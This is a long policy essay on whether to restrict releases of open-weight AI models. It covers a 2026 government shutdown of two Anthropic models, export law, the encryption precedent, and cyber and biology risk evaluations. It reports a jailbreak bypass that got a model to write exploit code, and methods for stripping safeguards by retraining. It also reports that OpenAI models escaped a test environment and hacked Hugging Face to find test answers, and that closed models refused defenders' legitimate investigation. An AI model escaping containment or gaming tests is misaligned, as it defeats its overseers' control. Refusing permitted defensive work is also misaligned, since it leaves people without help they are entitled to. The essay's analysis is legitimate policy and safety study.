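The civil-liberties objection to release restrictions, which doesn't depend on their effect on prices, is that they make it easier for governments to control how people use AI. If people can use advanced AI only through a few licensed services, a government has to deal with only a few companies. Officials could order them to cut off a person or a country, demand records of what customers asked, press for changes in what the models will answer, or punish a company that resisted. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them whatever orders the developer receives, and the developer has no record of the conversations.

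Governments and courts already use some of these powers. American investigators can get customer records from an online service with a subpoena, court order or warrant, depending on the type of record. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge hearing The New York Times's copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. China has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023, and DeepSeek's R1 model avoided questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre. Because DeepSeek had published the weights, the American company Perplexity was able to retrain the model in February 2025 to answer such questions. Open weights protect privacy less often than the argument implies, because many users rely on hosting companies to run the larger models, and those companies can also keep records and receive warrants.

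### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The case that advocates now cite most concerns two closed models. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both built on the same underlying model. Fable 5, for general customers, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department ordered the company on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States.

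The directive was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce can use to tell a single company, without public notice, that it now needs an export licence. Karen Freifeld of Reuters, which saw a copy, reported that Commerce's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Commerce also threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

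A report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, prompted the letter. The researchers had found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and Anthropic refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic told the same outlet that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source also said Anthropic never refused to fix anything. Both accounts come from interested parties, and most of the speakers are anonymous.

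Anthropic objected that the letter contained no specifics and that officials had described only a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users on that basis would halt new releases across the industry if the same standard applied to everyone. It still wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute and through a transparent process "grounded in technical facts".

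Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. It said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tried could produce the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese open-weight developer Moonshot. These were the company's own tests, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter backing its position, according to a Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald.

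On 26 June Commerce let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had committed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane, which had represented a customer that sued over the order, observed in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Lutnick's letter set no criteria for reimposing it and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

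The settlement touched on content and records as well as access. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also flags more harmless coding requests, which then go to Opus 4.8. Lutnick described the two weeks of talks as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Bove (2026) reported in *Fortune*, though the known changes concern security, not political opinions. Anthropic's published promises on records cover jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, not customers' ordinary conversations. The exact terms remain undisclosed. The company had already begun voluntarily keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get round the safeguards.

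### Whether the order was lawful

Export law has traditionally covered the transfer of things, including files and technical information. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The regulation that the letter cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, and the law firm knew of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it is a stretch to call a foreign customer's use of Fable a "release" of the model's technology, because the customer sends a prompt, receives an answer and never sees the weights or source code. Commerce could reply that customers can extract a model's abilities by distillation, but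 under its own rules theoretical access is not a release.

Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June what the order's legal and factual basis was and whether open-weight models with similar abilities remained unrestricted (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

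Legion LegalTech, an American customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, so no court settled the matter. The company's lawyers regretted that the question went unanswered in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The outcome weakens the usual reply that courts can restrain a licensing agency, because an order can have its effect and end before a judge rules. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law courts usually use to review agencies' decisions. A challenger has to show that the department exceeded its authority or violated the Constitution.

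A court did intervene in Anthropic's other dispute with the government. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted AI suppliers to allow their models to be used for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic sought exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February, President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In March, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its models on government work. A court then issued a preliminary injunction against the sanctions.

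### What customers and other governments concluded

Spencer Fane advised companies to write contracts that cover the sudden loss of a model through government action and to require suppliers to prove they could switch to another. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and educator, argued more broadly in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026) that countries and businesses now had good reason to invest in open-source AI that nobody could take away. Ng sits on Amazon's board, so he is not a neutral observer. But he criticised both the government and Anthropic, the latter because it had itself restricted Fable 5's use in AI research.

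The European Commission called the shutdown a further reason to strengthen Europe's technological sovereignty. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reported that European researchers disagreed about how to do this. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wanted Europe to build and run its own models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with Mythos and should secure access through contracts and trade threats. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned against counting on companies to keep releasing open weights. His warning looked prudent in July, when Beijing was apparently considering restricting exports of Chinese AI, including open-weight models, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026). A government can stop its own companies from publishing new versions, although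 it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Reiners (2026) thinks Europeans overreacted. In *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, he argues that the order was a hasty response to a reported jailbreak, and that Washington has less self-destructive ways to coerce its allies than switching off its most profitable companies. But he also reports that the EU asked for guaranteed access to advanced American chips and models and got nothing, and he expects cheap Chinese open-weight models to be tempting. European businesses have been less alarmed than their governments. Francesca Musiani, a French researcher quoted in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, says most still put productivity and performance ahead of full control over their AI and data.

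### Would release limits add to this power?

The US government shut down Fable 5 without any law restricting the release of models. Its executive order of 2 June expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, but ten days later it imposed a licence requirement on one company by letter. The shutdown was possible because the government read export law broadly and because one company could switch the models off. The government did not need restrictions on open weights to do this, so the case cannot by itself show that such restrictions would make governments more powerful.

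Restrictions on open-weight models could increase government control by removing alternatives to closed models. Suppose a business gains $10 per million tokens from using the best closed model, $9 from a rival closed model and $7 from the best open one, after paying for each. If the government cuts off the best closed model, the business loses $1 whether or not open models exist, because it can switch to the rival. If the government cuts off both closed models, the business loses $3 if it can switch to the open model and the full $10 if it cannot.

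The June order resembled the first situation because customers could still use Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so a ban on open weights would have made little difference to most of them that month. European governments worry about the second situation, in which every American supplier obeys Washington at once. That is plausible, given that in late June, while Fable 5 was offline, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at the government's request.

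Export law links publication to state power more directly. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself, whereas remote use of a model may not be an export at all. But the regulations generally exempt technology and software that anyone can freely obtain, so publishing a model's weights largely removes them from export controls. A ban on publication would therefore keep the weights of every advanced model in the category that the Commerce Department has the strongest claim to control.

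A licence would also give officials a new way to punish a company. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic could point to the timing of the sanctions as evidence of retaliation. An agency that declined to renew a licence could cite a safety test instead, and a court would find it harder to tell whether the refusal was sincere or retaliatory. Rozenshtein thinks the events of June show that Congress should set standards and a process. A statute that required published criteria, a deadline and a hearing would, though, give companies more protection than the June letter did. The FRONTIER Act's bar on other federal restrictions might not have stopped that letter, because the bar covers only restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk and the letter cited foreign military intelligence.

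### The encryption precedent

The closest legal precedent concerns encryption software. In the early 1990s the State Department classed strong encryption as a munition, so posting it online, where foreigners could copy it, required a licence. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. In 1996 a federal judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, held that the First Amendment protects source code, the text a programmer writes. She later struck down the licensing rules as a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking.

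President Clinton moved control of most encryption to the Commerce Department, which kept a similar licence requirement, and the suit continued as *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority objected to the officials' nearly unlimited discretion and to the lack of firm deadlines and prompt court review. It also stressed that it was not holding that all software is expressive. A few months later the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. In January 2000 Commerce began letting people publish encryption source code without prior review if they notified the government, and the larger panel never ruled.

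One appellate ruling that did survive was *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that the government may have more room to regulate what the code does. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

EFF says its challenge to the encryption export controls helped establish that "code is speech". Hoefer (2026) says in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the debates after the encryption suits settled that governments can control intangible code. The record supports a narrower version of each claim. Source code has some constitutional protection, but the strongest ruling against the export controls has no force as precedent. The government kept its authority over software but mostly stopped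 using it against published encryption.

Weights are harder to describe as speech than Snuffle's source code was. A programmer can read source code to learn how a method works, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way, and a training process set them rather than an author. They are more like a program's machine-readable form. But researchers do study weights to learn how models work, and scientists ordinarily publish them alongside papers. A court might well find that weights are both expressive and functional. It would then ask whether a restriction was aimed at the model's abilities, whether the government had a substantial interest and whether the rule restricted much more speech than it needed to. A ban based on evidence that a model could help build a weapon would have a fair chance of passing that test. An open-ended permit system with no deadlines would have the defects that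 troubled the Ninth Circuit panel, however a court classified weights.

### Where the civil-liberties groups differ

EFF objects to the Fable order on free-expression grounds. It argues that people need access to the best software tools, that the government singled out Anthropic while leaving similar models alone, and that export controls are unusually easy to abuse. It would accept "limited regulations" if real cybersecurity risks justified them and the rules were even-handed. The argument applies to users of closed models as much as to those who download weights. EFF wrongly attributes the controls to an executive order; they came from the Commerce letter.

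The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, argues that limits on open-weight models threaten liberty and innovation, and that open models can prevent a top-down system in which government interferes with access to information. It gives at least as much attention to competitiveness as to rights, and it does not want policy to favour either open or closed models. It also accepts that Chinese models in certain infrastructure may deserve scrutiny, which could support a narrow restriction.

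The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group in Washington, joined Mozilla and others in a March 2024 letter urging the Commerce Secretary to protect openness in AI. CDT's concern in the letter was the public benefit of open models, whereas EFF's argument about Fable begins with constitutional rights. The ACLU's part in the Junger case commits it to the view that code people write and publish should be protected, but leaves open what position it should take on model weights.

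### A supplier that can refuse

Open weights also remove a check on the state. Anthropic could try to keep its models out of mass domestic surveillance because the Pentagon needed its agreement to use them. A developer cannot enforce such a refusal once an agency has downloaded the weights. In 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted a Llama model for an intelligence chatbot. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta could not switch the model off.

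A supplier's refusal is a weak check on a government that can find another closed supplier with looser terms, and the sanctions against Anthropic show that a government can punish a supplier for refusing. Refusal is a stronger check when the best models are closed and several developers insist on the same limits. Governments can also afford the servers needed to run the largest open models, while most of their citizens cannot. A person who fears being watched more than losing access to AI could therefore reasonably prefer closed suppliers with strict terms to weights that any police force can download.

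## The case for restricting the release of dangerous models

The safety case for restricting release starts with the control a developer loses by publishing a model's weights. The developer can no longer refuse access to a police force or a terrorist, or see what either does with the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes this loss as permanent in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). AISI also credits open weights with private hosting, low running costs and safety research that needs access to weights, including some of its own, and does not regard them as a mistake in general.

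### Why publishing differs from selling access

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made this argument early, in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), and its form has changed little since. They accepted that open-source software had brought large net benefits, and they thought the models of 2023 were arguably not yet capable enough to cause the most extreme harms. But they worried that later models might help a non-expert make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, and they concluded that some of those models should not be open to everyone, "at least not initially".

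Anyone with some training in machine learning can remove a published model's safeguards. Teaching the model new dangerous skills is harder because it also requires suitable data. Seger and colleagues estimated that the computing used to train the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, while anyone could rent the chips to run it for about $4 an hour. Publishing a model therefore gives away the expensive part. A criminal who needs only a few good answers may need little computing power.

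Some users of an open-weight model also have a reason to refuse safety updates. People usually want updates to ordinary software because they fix faults that could hurt them. A safety update to an AI model often removes an ability, so users who want that ability will keep the old version.

Seger and colleagues tentatively concluded that publishing highly capable AI models helps attackers more than publishing software does. Open-source programmers argue, with good reason, that publishing software code helps defenders more, because attackers can often find flaws without seeing the code, and once somebody writes a patch, automatic updates spread it quickly. To compare AI models with software, Seger and colleagues used a set of questions from Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe. They considered whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, how many people will work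 on defences, whether a good fix exists, and how fast it can reach everyone who needs it.

Defence looks weakest in biology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon. Defending against it would take years even in the best case, for which he cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines. Unlike a software company, which can patch millions of machines overnight, a government has to develop a vaccine, test it, manufacture it and persuade people to take it.

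The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than a hundred experts helped to write, takes a similar view of the trade-off. It finds that open weights have large benefits for research and for users with few resources, but it warns of the same permanent loss of control that AISI describes.

Seger and colleagues saw options between full publication and secrecy. A developer could first offer a model through its own service, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights later if few new safeguards proved necessary. In the meantime, it could give outside researchers deeper access. But a developer that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't, unless a rule makes everyone wait. A cautious company therefore has a sincere reason to want regulation, though to outsiders its lobbying would look much like an attempt to raise rivals' costs.

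### Amodei's statement of 27 July 2026

Amodei set out Anthropic's position while the industry letter on open weights was collecting signatures. Officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and critics had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

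His main worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression at home. He thinks publishing model weights makes no difference to this danger, since the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret for its own army and security services. His secondary worry is that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models will not reliably follow their developers' intentions. He thinks open-weight models may pose a higher risk here than closed ones. But he argues that barring American businesses from using open-weight models would not help, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to carry out such attacks. A ban would protect American AI companies from competition, which he says has never been his goal.

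He proposed three measures instead:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling, a view that belongs to a wider argument about computing power.
- Governments should deter industrial-scale distillation, which he says allows Chinese developers to come within a few months of the best American models with fewer chips.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should undergo mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He welcomed industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

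Amodei agreed with the industry letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He disputed its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely and wanted tests to settle the question.

Amodei's position is narrower than his critics claimed, and it rejects the measure that would have helped Anthropic's sales most directly. But he did not say what should happen when a model does badly in a test. A closed developer could add filters and monitoring and release the model anyway, but an open developer can't rely on either and might have to keep the weights private. Identical tests could therefore stop open releases more often than closed ones. Amodei also acknowledged that testing would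 have to be global to work, including in China. He thinks limited cooperation is possible because biological weapons threaten China too.

### How to judge whether a release adds danger

A release that nobody can reverse does little harm if it adds nothing to what attackers already have. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to estimate this marginal risk. Their group included staff of Meta, Mozilla and Hugging Face, which promote or publish open models, as well as academics. The method has six steps:

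1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add harm that those defences would not stop.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues used the automated search for software flaws as an example. Attackers, whether lone hackers or states, already had free tools that look for flaws, and defenders could use the same tools to find and fix the flaws first. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with open models. New AI tools would also help defenders, who have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low, assuming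 that defenders would keep getting better tools than attackers and would invest in using them.

Kapoor and colleagues reached a different conclusion when they applied the same six steps to fake sexual images of real people, finding that open models posed considerable marginal risk. Image software existed long before AI, but open models let people without any skill make such pictures of a particular person on a laptop or phone. Developers of closed models could enforce limits that users of open models easily avoided. The researchers found no easy defence beyond targeting the specially adapted models and the sites that spread the images.

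Kapoor and colleagues were sceptical of the evidence on biological weapons. They noted that open models could produce accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so could a search engine, and two recent studies had found that language models gave no significant advantage over the internet for finding it. Information may also not be the main obstacle to making a weapon. They reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out parts of the analysis, so those studies alone could not show that open models increased the danger. In November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* still found that most evaluations do not systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models.

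Marginal risk is an incomplete guide to whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that their method does not weigh harms against benefits and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. The baseline also shifts with every release. Suppose each new open model makes an attack a tenth more likely to succeed than the last one did. Every developer can truthfully say that its own model adds little, yet after ten releases the attack is 2.6 times as likely to succeed. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI raised this concern in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) and advised developers to consider the absolute level of danger as well. The FRONTIER Act deals with the problem by leaving other AI models out of the comparison, but this means an emergency order could apply to a model that adds no danger beyond that of models already in circulation.

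### Cyberattacks

Models have become much better at hacking since Kapoor and colleagues' assessment. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

The estimate comes from two kinds of test. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that call for ten years of experience. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February. The other test was a 32-step simulated attack on a company network of about twenty machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in the attack as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI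 considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that type.

The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. AISI warned that it had not tried to get the best performance from the open models, and cautioned against assuming that they would soon match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had made unusually large gains in April.

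British and American government testers then examined Kimi K3 before the Chinese company Moonshot released its weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in which a model turns known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2 had scored 24 per cent. K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, the most serious outcome, which the strongest models achieved on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. On the simulated company network, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, and finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

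TechInformed noted that one success shows K3 can complete the attack under test conditions, but not how reliably it could break into real companies. The simulated network had a deliberate route in, no staff defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers also switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so their lead over K3 was larger in the tests than it would be for an ordinary customer seeking help with an attack. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

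Weak safeguards are common among the open models that governments have tested. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 would help develop attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. It resisted some forms of manipulation better than other Chinese open models, however. A Just Security commentary that argues for restricting Chinese AI cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all.

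In cybersecurity, the marginal risk of an open release comes mostly from the loss of safeguards. A closed model of similar ability has usually been on sale for months, but its developer blocks or records many attempts at misuse. Those safeguards sometimes fail, as the Fable 5 bypass showed, so open release adds less risk than a comparison of refusal rates suggests. The delay before an equally capable open model appears gives defenders a few months to find and fix flaws, and a rule that lengthened the delay would give them more time. An American rule alone would not have lengthened it in 2026, because GLM-5.2, V4-Pro and Kimi K3 all come from Chinese companies, and the US government could not have stopped people in other countries from downloading them.

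### Biological weapons

Concern about biology begins with how much models know. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI found that models outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory procedures and working out why an experiment failed. These tests don't show whether a person without laboratory skills could use the answers.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Half could use the internet but no AI. The other half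 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The trial is therefore a fair approximation of the help novices could get from an equally capable open model with its safeguards removed.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, against 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference well within chance. More of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), and they did so about six days sooner. They also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues pooled the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

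The trial was too small to answer its main question because the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and no participant carried the work through from beginning to end. On the other hand, more practised users might have gained more from AI, since participants had only four hours of training in using it and 40 per cent of those with access never uploaded an image for the model to examine.

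The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make complex laboratory work easy for beginners. It is weaker evidence about trained biologists, who can spot a wrong answer, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

OpenAI studied a more determined attacker in August 2025, before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models. Wallace and colleagues imagined a technically skilled group with a computing budget in the millions of dollars that could retrain the model but not build one from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained others to maximize their ability in biology and hacking, and compared them with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and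 Alibaba.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" danger level, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The version retrained for hacking also scored below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field even after retraining, and that on most biology tests another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

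OpenAI evaluated its own model, though it published the method and involved outside testers. Its researchers did not retrain the rival open models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. They also acknowledged that gpt-oss might have performed better with better data or tools. The reassuring findings apply to one model from August 2025, and Wallace and colleagues expected that if progress continued, even small open models could reach the High level.

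### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

If developers could keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, an attacker would have no simple safeguard to remove, and publishing the model would be much safer. OpenAI tried a mild version of this with gpt-oss. It filtered hazardous material from the training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model that had no such reduction, not to refuse requests. The two did about equally well on biology, so halving the data had made no clear difference, although the researchers thought this might also mean that an attacker would gain little by restoring the data.

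Stricter filtering has worked better in smaller models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats before training models with about 7 billion weights. The filtered models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through as many as 10,000 steps of further training, and they lost no measurable ability elsewhere. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool, so an attacker who can find the right documents could get round the filtering.

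Filtering also suits biology better than hacking. A developer can leave out specialised virology and still sell a useful general assistant, whereas finding and exploiting software flaws mostly takes ordinary programming skills. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss failed at hacking mainly because of general weaknesses, such as poor time management and mistakes with tools, which developers are working to fix. Amodei mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio, an AI research company, into training models in separable parts, which he thought might make open releases safer. If such methods prove reliable, a regulator could accept them instead of restricting publication.

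### Defenders who need the same models

The strongest evidence against restricting cyber-capable open models comes from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, whose staff turned to GLM-5.2 after closed models refused to help them investigate. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said its staff used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and did in hours what would usually take days. Because they ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines, the analysis did not send the stolen passwords and keys in the logs outside the company's systems.

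Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an attack. It also said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, a qualification that advocates of open weights often omit.

Hugging Face did not know at the time that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI (2026) disclosed their role on 21 July. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had escaped their test environment and searched for the answers to the test. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that they found the answers, and cites a Bloomberg report that the work took the models hours and would have taken a skilled person weeks. A ban on publishing weights would not have prevented this attack, because the models that carried it out were closed and under their developer's control.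 A ban that covered GLM-5.2 would have slowed the response.

David Sacks cited the incident to argue that there is "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue", as quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026). He also repeated a developer's claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security flaws that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on. Nobody appears to have verified that claim. Sacks's point concerns the safeguards on closed models, and a closed developer could address it by loosening those safeguards for defenders.

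Closed developers already give approved security teams versions of their models with fewer limits, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Approved access would let a bank or a large software company investigate an attack without giving the same ability to everyone. It works less well for a small firm that discovers an intruder and has no time to apply, and it does not help a victim that is unwilling to send its secrets to another company. It also lets a few developers decide who may use the best tools to defend themselves, which is the kind of power that critics of restriction object to.

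The argument that open models help defenders is strongest where defenders can act on what they learn. Someone who finds a flaw in a widely used program can get it fixed for every user, but a hospital with an unrestricted model would still lack a vaccine. The case for restriction is therefore weaker for a model that is dangerous mainly for its hacking ability than for one that could help a novice make a pathogen, even if the two appear to add a similar amount of risk.

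### Whether restriction could itself prevent concentration

Some supporters of restriction respond to the charge that it entrenches leading companies and governments by arguing that open release could also concentrate power. They say that open weights could help an autocrat take or keep power, and that a disaster caused by an open model could lead governments to seize far more control than any licensing law would give them. Both claims are plausible, but there is little direct evidence for either.

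Seger and colleagues listed surveillance among the dangers of open models, noting that authoritarian governments could use AI to analyse far more data about their citizens at far lower cost. A company that keeps its model closed could refuse to serve such a government. But a large state can train its own models, which is why Amodei, who fears AI-enabled autocracy more than any other danger, considers open release irrelevant to that danger. The argument for restriction applies better to a small dictatorship, or a faction planning a coup, that could not build a good model itself. Even then, a restriction would have to cover most of the world's capable developers, since these groups could otherwise download a Chinese model instead of an American one. It would also take the models away from the government's opponents, who are less likely to have another supplier.

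The disaster argument has some historical support. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and some of its temporary surveillance powers lasted until 2020. In March 2020 Hungary's parliament allowed the government to rule by decree for as long as the COVID-19 emergency continued. An attack with an AI-designed pathogen would probably bring harsher controls on AI than anything now before Congress, and the largest companies would be the most likely to survive them.

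The strength of this argument for restriction depends on how much open models raise the chance of such an attack. Suppose they raise it from 1.0 to 1.2 per cent a year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one attack goes from about 9.6 to 11.4 per cent. A completely effective ban would then prevent an attack, and the emergency powers that would follow it, in about one decade out of 55, but it would concentrate power in all 55. If open models instead raised the chance to 5 per cent a year, the ban would prevent an attack in about three decades out of ten. The trial of novices and the gpt-oss tests suggest that the models of 2025 were nearer the lower figure, but those results may not hold for later models. The argument therefore gives some support to restricting the few models that tests show could help cause mass deaths, and very little to restricting the rest.

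## The case that computing power, not release rules, is what concentrates AI

A third position in the debate over release restrictions is that chips, data and training cost so much that a few companies will dominate AI whatever the law lets others publish. Some of its supporters run AI companies and want regulation. Others distrust those companies and think talk of openness benefits them. Most people in the debate assume instead that the law will largely decide how concentrated AI becomes.

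### Baker, Amodei and their critics

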